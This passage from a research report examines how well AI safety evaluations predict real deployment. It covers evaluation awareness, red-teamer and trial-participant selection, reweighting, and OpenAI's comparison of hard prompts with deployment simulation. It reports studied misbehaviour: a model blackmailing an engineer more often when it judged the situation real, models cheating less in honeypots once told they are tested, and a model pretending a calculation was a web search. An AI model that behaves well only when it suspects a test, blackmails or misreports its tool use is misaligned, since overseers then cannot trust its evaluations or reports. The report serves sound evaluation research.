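The true rate is 2.9%. If the model behaves as it would in real use, reweighting recovers that figure exactly. If it behaves better than it would in real use, reweighting gives an estimate one-fifth of the true rate. The uncorrected estimate of 2.1% is then closer, but only because the over-representation of shortcuts happens to offset the model's better behaviour. If the model responds as if the evaluator wants the task finished at any cost, the estimate is more than twice the true rate.

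### How recognisable the tests are

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each full transcript and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from production. They also used monitors to search the original model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story.

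The comparison covered production conversations, traditional tests and simulated deployment, in which the model writes a new response to the opening of a real conversation.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | States that its alignment is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
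| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. The production figures come from about 300,000 conversations. Sampling error could hardly explain a gap between 5% and 99%, even though the smallest test set had only 360 transcripts.

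The classification figures show that the tests are recognisable, but do not establish that GPT-5.2 recognised them while it was working. The detector was given the whole transcript and asked a direct question. It relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its apparent mistakes in production involved users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognition also matters less in some tests, such as a mathematics exam, where the model still has to solve the problem.

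Alignment tests are a greater concern because the model can often choose the behaviour it expects the evaluator to reward. Williams and colleagues found that stated awareness and metagaming were judged to have affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployment. The simulated conversations were hard to distinguish from production conversations because their opening messages came from real users. OpenAI considers its traditional tests that draw on production traffic largely free of this problem for the same reason. The hard prompts in those traditional tests may still be unrepresentative, even if they don't look like tests.

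Searching for explicit statements will miss much of a model's awareness that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of the reward-hacking transcripts, but reasoned about grading or oversight in 76% of them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never stated any awareness in agentic misalignment scenarios, so it relies on signs of awareness in their internal activity instead. Awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Adding convincing company emails may therefore do little to reduce awareness if the task is still strange.

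Training can increase this kind of reasoning even when developers do not train on alignment tests. OpenAI found that stated awareness in such tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a phase of o3's training that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. Several measures of awareness also rose during training when a high score would block deployment, but they did not rise significantly when a low score would block it. The evaluator told the model in both versions that it was being evaluated. The conflict that makes a scenario useful for finding failures can therefore also prompt a model to think about the test.

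### When awareness makes a model look safer

Evaluators have mostly worried that a model will behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's blackmail study contains some evidence for this. When asked to consider whether its situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This is only an association, because whatever made some runs seem less real could also have made blackmail less likely.

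Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more convincing. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. An Anthropic system card, quoted in Ivanov's short-form posts, describes a similar experiment in which suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the increase.

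*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports on tests of models in a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the other honeypots that peralice tried, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. This suggests honeypots may now make the model look more honest than it is. However, the work took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed especially informative in earlier experiments.

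Anthropic's audits leave unclear how much evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected internal signs of evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour up or down.

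### When a model misreads the test

Estimates from these tests could need adjusting in either direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in production. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in comparable production situations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in use.

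Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the test or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and production also stated an incorrect objective most often.

A model can recognise a test and still fail it by misunderstanding what the evaluator wants. In OpenAI's earlier example, a model realises that its alignment is being tested but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. When the model reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

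This may also explain why peralice's single sentence affected Fable 5.2 when a bare statement had no significant effect on the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied. The sentence mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. The models also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. It still suggests that evaluators should record what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it notices the test.

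### Were the paired situations comparable?

The gap between an agent's results in tests and in production is informative only to the extent that the cases match. Hsu and Arnesen define the gap using production decisions that test a "comparable distinction", but these could still differ from the test cases in difficulty. Suppose that, in both tests and production, an agent succeeds in 95% of cases with a clear restriction and 70% of cases with an ambiguous one. If 80% of test cases are ambiguous but only 20% of production cases are, its success rate will be 75% in the test and 90% in production, a 15-point gap due entirely to the selection of cases.

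Grading could widen the gap further. An evaluator who builds a test knows where the restriction is and what would break it, while someone reading production transcripts has to work out both. If the production grader overlooks subtle violations and counts them as successes, the model will seem to behave better in real use than it does.

The experiment with stated objectives avoids these problems because it changes the description of the test rather than the mix of cases. It is good evidence that a model's beliefs about the objective can change its results, but it does not show how much of the gap between tests and production those beliefs explain. Telling an agent the correct objective also gives it a clue about the right answer, so this could have a larger effect than the agent's own guess would. With only six models, the association between wrong guesses and large gaps could reflect some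 other difference in their training.

Making a model less aware that it is being tested would not by itself make the test comparable to real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a test in which a model designs a company's security systems and believes the work is real. The test may still predict the model's behaviour poorly if its actual job puts it in a different setting. A cleaner comparison would reproduce decisions from production in a test environment and vary only the features that mark it as a test, so that the choice of cases could not explain any difference in behaviour.

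Reproducing an agent's work faithfully is difficult because a developer can't safely let an unreleased model send real emails or alter live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model was shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right moment, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

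## Who takes part: red-teamers, volunteers and trial participants

In many safety tests, people attack models, use them in experiments or judge their responses. Evaluators select these people as well as the prompts, and many of those invited decline. Participants can therefore differ a lot from the people a safety claim is about.

### Red-teamers chosen for skill and persistence

Evaluators looking for failures have good reason to recruit skilled attackers. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the safeguard described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Most had tried to jailbreak models before, and some hunted for bugs full time. Not everyone invited became active, so the participants were also self-selected. Their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would get past the safeguard.

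The measured success rate also depends on how persistent participants are. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers in the United States attacked versions of GPT-5-Mini. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model but in only 1.5% of attempts, because they made about 33 attempts per task. If every attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, someone who gave up after three attempts would succeed in about 4% of tasks.

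Success against a version with further training fell to 11.7% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts. The red-teamers made about 52 attempts per task against this version, so the per-task figures compare the two models at different levels of effort. (Part of the increase may be automatic, if people stopped once they had succeeded.)

Averages also hide differences between red-teamers. Suppose everyone has a 1.5% chance of success per attempt. About 39% of them will succeed at least once in 33 attempts. Now suppose one in ten has a 10.5% chance and the rest have 0.5%. The average chance is still 1.5%, but only 23% will succeed at least once. That includes 97% of the skilled group and 15% of the others. An evaluator who recruited only from the skilled group would therefore report a much higher success rate for the same model than one who recruited only from the others.

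The skill a red-teamer needs depends on the harm being tested. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that 20 people from often-stereotyped groups made 82 attacks, of which 52 (63%) succeeded. This rate can't be compared directly with the 1.5% above, because each attack was a conversation averaging nearly seven exchanges and the target was a different kind of harm. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier exercises by whether they used expert red-teamers, subject specialists or crowdworkers. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which type of participant was used and how many attempts were made.

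### Who enters a trial of dangerous help

An uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who don't. It has *internal validity* if the difference between the groups is a sound estimate of AI's effect on the participants, and *external validity* if that effect carries over to other people and settings. Random assignment supports internal validity, but for external validity researchers still have to find participants who resemble the people they are worried about.

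Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about their uplift studies. Fifteen of the 16 studies discussed were randomised trials, but most of them recruited people who were easy to reach, for example through partner organisations or social media. The interviews also had a selection problem, since 37 of the 53 experts approached did not take part and only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

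Three studies tested whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused. Participants carried out laboratory tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) and worked on problems on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used AI.

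| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, biology part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rule | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Self-reported beginners in biology | At least one relevant college course, but no completed major or minor |
| Participants | 153 | 57 | 139 |
| Length | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours per task | One or two days |
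| Result without AI | 6.6% finished the core tasks | About 5% accuracy | Comparison group |
| Result with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks | Just over 17% accuracy | No material improvement |

Hong and colleagues' result applies most directly to people like their participants, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area who could spare eight weeks. It is also imprecise. Participants with AI succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of those without it, but the 95% interval was 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), cautions that it covers only one threat, a beginner working alone, and that participants may not have learned to use the models well. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

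A trial's result depends on the models as much as on the people. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and lab notebooks. They found that the mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and responded poorly to badly written prompts. In one task, only 29 of the 60 participants with AI who requested materials ended up with an approach that could have worked. The trial therefore can't show what beginners could do with current models.

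Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The participants were beginners in biology but not necessarily in other relevant skills. Of the 57, 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and some had experience in prompt engineering. The other ten switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. This study found a much larger benefit than the laboratory trial, but the tasks differed as well as the people, so the choice of participants may not explain the gap.

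Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, invited over 7,000 people to a study that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 supplied usable results. The paper gives one combined figure for those who failed the entry test and any who dropped out between registration and analysis. The only material improvement was in the radiological part.

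They excluded people with no scientific training because they thought such people couldn't act on a model's guidance. This is a form of predictive enrichment, since it removes participants whom AI is unlikely to help. They also excluded people with more expertise, partly because they thought existing ability would inflate the measured effect. Random assignment should prevent that, because experts would raise both groups' scores. Including them would increase the effect only if AI helped experts more than beginners.

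AI might help experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, although neither gain was statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues had good reason to exclude experts, because they wanted to know whether AI enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. Their result therefore does not cover how much AI helps people who already could.

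Researchers also choose which attacker the participants imitate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial's designers picked a novice attacker and a scenario they expected a wide audience to find convincing, though such a scenario is not necessarily likely. They warn that the result may not apply to other biological threats.

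### People who drop out

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed at least five sessions. The main analysis kept them in their assigned groups. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

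A run-in period removes people before random assignment, so the groups stay comparable. Removing people afterwards can make the groups differ, for example if struggling participants are more likely to leave when they have no AI to help them. There is little sign of that in this trial, where the AI group lost 13 people and the other group lost 12, including two from each group who had succeeded at the task. But the higher success rates apply only to people who would keep attending for eight weeks.

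### Developers who would not work without AI

Hong and colleagues also excluded anyone who refused random assignment. Such refusals seriously affected an experiment by METR (2026) on whether AI speeds up programming. Fifty-seven experienced developers submitted over 800 of their own tasks, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had joined an earlier study and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero effect.

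METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

The developers held back tasks on which AI would have helped most. They did this before METR assigned tasks to the two groups, so it did not make the groups unequal. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI saves 5% of the time on the 70% that developers submit and 50% on the 30% they withhold. The trial would correctly find a 5% saving on the submitted tasks, but the saving across all their work would be 18.5%.

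Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once METR had banned AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. This threatens internal validity because, if people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the longest times are missing from the group without AI, and AI looks less useful than it is.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for the mix of tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall. Its author chose assumptions to favour a large speedup, so the 20% shows how much selection might matter and is not a best estimate.

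METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. As people come to rely on AI, they could refuse to join uplift trials too. If the people AI helps most stay out because they might have to work without it, the trial will underestimate the danger.

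### Consenting users and paid raters

Consent can also bias a sample of conversations. WildChat, for example, contains conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. Suppose that 10% of all conversations are about private matters, and that users share these half as often as other conversations. If a model fails in 2% of private conversations and 0.2% of the rest, its true failure rate is 0.38%, but the rate in the shared conversations is about 0.29%. Sampling the shared conversations at random would not remove this bias.

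Two people paid to judge harm can disagree without either being careless. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) repeatedly sampled five ratings of an AI-generated image from one demographic group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased between 24 and 28 images that other raters marked safe. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher average harm scores than men did.

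*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that demographic groups applied partly different rules when rating safety, but it warns against concluding that a rater's identity causes a particular judgement and against predicting an individual's values from their group.

Majority voting can hide a minority's view even when the pool of raters is representative. If 10% of raters consider an image harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will flag it less than 1% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to decide whose judgement the failure rate should reflect, and to report disagreements between groups as well as the combined verdict.

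### Reweighting a trial to another population

The covariance identity from the start of this report also applies to people. Let τ(x) be the effect of AI access on people of type x, and let w(x) be their share of the trial divided by their share of the target population. Then

**average effect in the trial − average effect in the target population = Cov(τ(x), w(x))**

Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the average effect in the trial but does not change this covariance. The gap disappears if AI helps everyone equally or if the trial contains each type of person in the right proportion. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* makes the same point about medicine.

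If researchers know which traits matter, they can reweight the participants to match the target population. In a hypothetical trial, for example, being a student would matter if AI helped students less than it helped other beginners.

| | Students | Other beginners | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in success rate from AI | 2 points | 12 points | |
| Share of trial | 80% | 20% | 4 points |
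| Share of target population | 30% | 70% | 9 points |
| Weight for each participant | 0.375 | 3.5 | |

Each weight is 1/w(x). When there are many traits, researchers instead combine the trial with a sample of the target population and estimate π(x), the probability that a person with traits x is in the trial rather than the sample. They weight each participant in proportion to (1 − π(x))/π(x), a method that *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest* calls inverse odds of participation weighting.

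*Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* used this method to apply the results of a trial of about 51,000 people to a population of 5.7 million. The researchers capped the largest weights, since a few heavily weighted people can dominate the result. Reweighting also reduces precision. In the invented example, 150 reweighted participants would give roughly the precision of 59 unweighted ones. According to *Transporting*, one strength of the method is that researchers can inspect the size and distribution of the weights.

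The method depends on two assumptions, which *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention* sets out for a trial in schools. First, the trial must include people comparable to everyone in the target population. If nobody in an uplift trial is as determined as an attacker, reweighting cannot correct for that. Second, the average effect among people with the same measured traits must be the same in the trial and the target population. Suppose beginners in the target population would gain 24 points rather than 12, because they are more motivated than those who volunteered. The true average gain would be 17.4 points, but reweighting would still give 9.

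More elaborate methods have the same problem. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* describes one that combines a model of who takes part with a model of the outcome. Only one of the two models has to be correct, but the method is still valid only if researchers measured the relevant differences.

Researchers running misuse trials have no representative sample of would-be attackers to use as the target population. They can instead report the effect for each type of participant, so that readers can calculate the average effect for different mixes. In the invented example, any mix of the two groups gives an average gain between 2 and 12 points, though real estimates would be less precise. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that experience with biology or AI changed the effect of AI access on one task, but their trial was too small to rule out a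 substantial difference.

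## Hard prompts against a representative sample: OpenAI's forecasting study

A developer can learn how misleading a test built from selected prompts is by using it to forecast a model's behaviour, then checking the forecast after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI in a study published in June 2026. They made one set of forecasts from the company's hard prompts, which target earlier models' failures, and another from a uniform sample of real conversations. OpenAI uses the hard prompts for system cards and launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

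### How the study worked

Deployment simulation replays old conversations using a new model. The researchers drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut off each conversation after that message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had catalogued, and an AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, measured how often the known kinds occurred. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

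The grader looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Eight concerned misconduct by the model, such as inventing facts, lying about what its tools returned, or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The last was any statement by the model that it was being evaluated. Hard prompts existed for only nine of the harmful-content categories, so the two methods can be compared only on those.

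The study used about 1.3 million real conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. More than half came from GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing its results. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the production results. The main analysis uses this second set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

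### Turning hard-prompt scores into forecasts

Williams and colleagues had to convert the hard-prompt scores into production rates. For each category they fitted the line

log(production rate) = α log(hard-prompt failure rate) + β

to the three earlier models, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score. If α is 1, halving the failures on hard prompts predicts half as many in production. If α is 0, the hard-prompt score makes no difference to the forecast. The researchers added half a failure to every count, because zero has no logarithm.

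Sexual content involving minors is one example. GPT-5 failed on 0.9% of the hard prompts and on 2.4 of every 100,000 replies in production. The corresponding rates were 8.7% and 9.4 for GPT-5.1, and 0.9% and 7.2 for GPT-5.2. A line fitted to these figures has an α of about 0.36. GPT-5.4 failed on 3.4% of the hard prompts, which corresponds to about 7 failures per 100,000 replies on that line. The forecast from the simulation was 7.9, and the actual rate was 12.3.

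GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had the same score on the hard prompts, but GPT-5.2 failed three times as often in production, so no line converting scores to production failure rates can fit both models. The conversion did give the hard prompts one advantage, because it used production data that an evaluator with only a set of prompts would not have. But it estimated two numbers from just three models, which makes any forecast fragile.

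### Did failures become more or less common?

The direction of change is the easiest thing to forecast. Nine categories and three releases give 27 changes, and the table shows how many each method predicted correctly. The last two rows are recounts from the study's published results.

| Changes counted | Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
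| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All except extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes, where the simulation did much better. That is reasonable, because small changes, such as the fall in self-harm failures from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, may be due to chance. But a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so the result for all 27 is closer to the accuracy someone using the forecasts would have seen.

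Extremism accounts for three of the hard prompts' six errors on large changes. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In production, the rate rose to 2.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The test had become too easy to detect these changes, which is a serious fault but different from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, the two methods were almost equally accurate overall, though the simulation still got nine of the ten large changes right and the hard prompts got seven.

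In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the figures of 12 of 13 and 7 of 13 to the GPT-5.4 study, but those figures combine all three releases. Only four of the large changes came with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all four and the hard prompts predicted two, but four changes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### How often each failure occurred

A forecast of the rate itself is more demanding. The researchers scored each one by how improbable it made the observed result. If the model failed in K of N replies, a forecast rate p received the loss

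loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate. The simulation had a lower loss than the hard prompts in six of the nine categories. To test the average difference, the researchers recalculated it with every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the nine category differences. Of the 512 combinations, 24 gave the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value was 0.047.

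Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the conversion of the hard-prompt scores after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved the hard prompts' forecasts, so the simulation led in six categories instead of eight, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. In the forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release, the simulation had led in seven categories, with a p-value of 0.13.

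Almost all of the simulation's advantage came from three categories: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts for both non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. The conversion turned those scores into forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 failures per 100,000, respectively. The simulation forecast 12.0 and 1.3, and the real rates were 11.4 and 4.6. In the other six categories, the two methods had nearly equal average losses, and the hard prompts gave the closer forecast for harassment.

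The researchers also compared the simulation with a forecast that requires no testing, that the new model will fail as often as the last one. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). It forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple, from 65 to 198 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 207. But it also forecast that invented facts would fall from 268 to 127, and they rose to 322.

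Here too the researchers corrected an error after seeing the results. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 rather than 268, which made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The simulation's average loss was lower than the old rate's before the correction and higher after it, but neither difference was significant.

The old rate did well as a forecast because many failures were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This favours the simulation, because developers run these tests largely to detect big changes, but it is weaker evidence than a win across all 20 categories would have been.

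Two of the study's more impressive figures should also be compared with the result of repeating an earlier model's rates. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates imply a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both. Even a simple forecast can achieve a high correlation when some failures are always a hundred times as common as others.

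### Do relative changes carry over?

The FDA generally expects relative changes to carry over between high-risk and low-risk patients. If they also carried over from hard prompts to ordinary use, evaluators could ignore the absolute failure rates and trust the percentage changes. The study reports results for successive models, so we can check this directly.

| Category and models compared | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 in production |
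|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 8.7% to 0.9% (down 90%) | 9.4 to 7.2 (down 23%) |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% (down 87%) | 38.0 to 17.8 (down 53%) |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% (down 41%) | 53.0 to 88.7 (up 67%) |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% (up 128%) | 35.2 to 19.7 (down 44%) |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 24.1% to 29.4% (up 22%) | 32.0 to 70.4 (up 120%) |
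| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 19.0% to 21.0% (up 11%) | 56.0 to 63.4 (up 13%) |

If the 90% fall in the first row had carried over to production, GPT-5.2 would have produced sexual content involving minors about once in 100,000 replies, but it did so seven times. The production rates rest on only about 19 cases for GPT-5.1 and 14 for GPT-5.2, so the real change could have been anything from a 60% fall to a 50% rise, but not a 90% fall. The hard prompts overstated GPT-5.1's rate by a factor of about 930 and GPT-5.2's by about 125, so an evaluator who used the first factor to correct GPT-5.2's result would have underestimated its production rate about sevenfold.

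A change on hard prompts can also be smaller than the change in production, as it was for harassment in GPT-5.1, or go in the opposite direction. In the last row, the two changes matched closely. The rows were deliberately selected to include some of the worst mismatches, but even a few show that evaluators can't assume a relative change on hard prompts will carry over to production.

The choice of prompts may not explain all of the differences. OpenAI ran the hard-prompt tests in its GPT-6 Astra system card without the safeguards used with released models. If it tested earlier models the same way, a change in those safeguards would affect only the production rate. Users also change what they ask for. In many categories, production rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during those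 weeks. For sexual content involving minors, however, the simulation forecast a fall from 12.6 to 9.9 per 100,000, or 21%. This is close to the real fall, which suggests that the hard prompts were the main cause of the difference in this case.

### What the uniform sample leaves out

The researchers sampled uniformly, but only from the conversations they could use. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, OpenAI's own staff, its coding agent Codex and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on its models. They also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons.

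Like WildChat's consent rule, these exclusions bias the estimate if the model fails at a different rate in the missing conversations. For example, people might choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal this bias, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the production conversations. It can't reveal grading errors either, because GPT-5 Thinking graded both sets. A false-alarm rate of one in 20,000 would give a model that never failed a measured failure rate of 5 per 100,000. Accurate forecasts therefore show that the simulation predicts what this grader will find in this part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic.

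The simulation also has the new model write only one reply, in a conversation that an older model helped shape. Users may ask a more capable model for different things. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but a major new feature could still change the mix of conversations more than any of these releases did.

### The calculator-hacking miss

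The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had carried out a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, when in fact the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

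forecast / real rate = (rate when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations / rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own) × (rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own / real rate)

The first factor measures the effect of using an older model's conversations, and the second measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that they generated replies through different software from the system that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

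Sampling more conversations would not have helped, because the model behaved differently in the simulation than in real use. The error could easily affect other behaviours that depend on tools, and Williams and colleagues accept that misses of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

Calculator hacking is also the best example of what the method can find. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no hard prompts for it. The researchers' automated audit later found it in a simulation of that release. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it is weak evidence of how many new failures such an audit would miss. The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new kind of misconduct. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times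 in 700,000 conversations.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection described earlier. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would fail less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

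WildChat did better than its contents would suggest, since its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 3% of those sampled consist only of a greeting. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For each kind of failure, they ranked the models by how often it occurred on WildChat and again by how often it occurred in production. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is well above chance but far from a reliable ranking. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also showed up on WildChat at about the rate seen in production, even though the original conversations came from earlier models.

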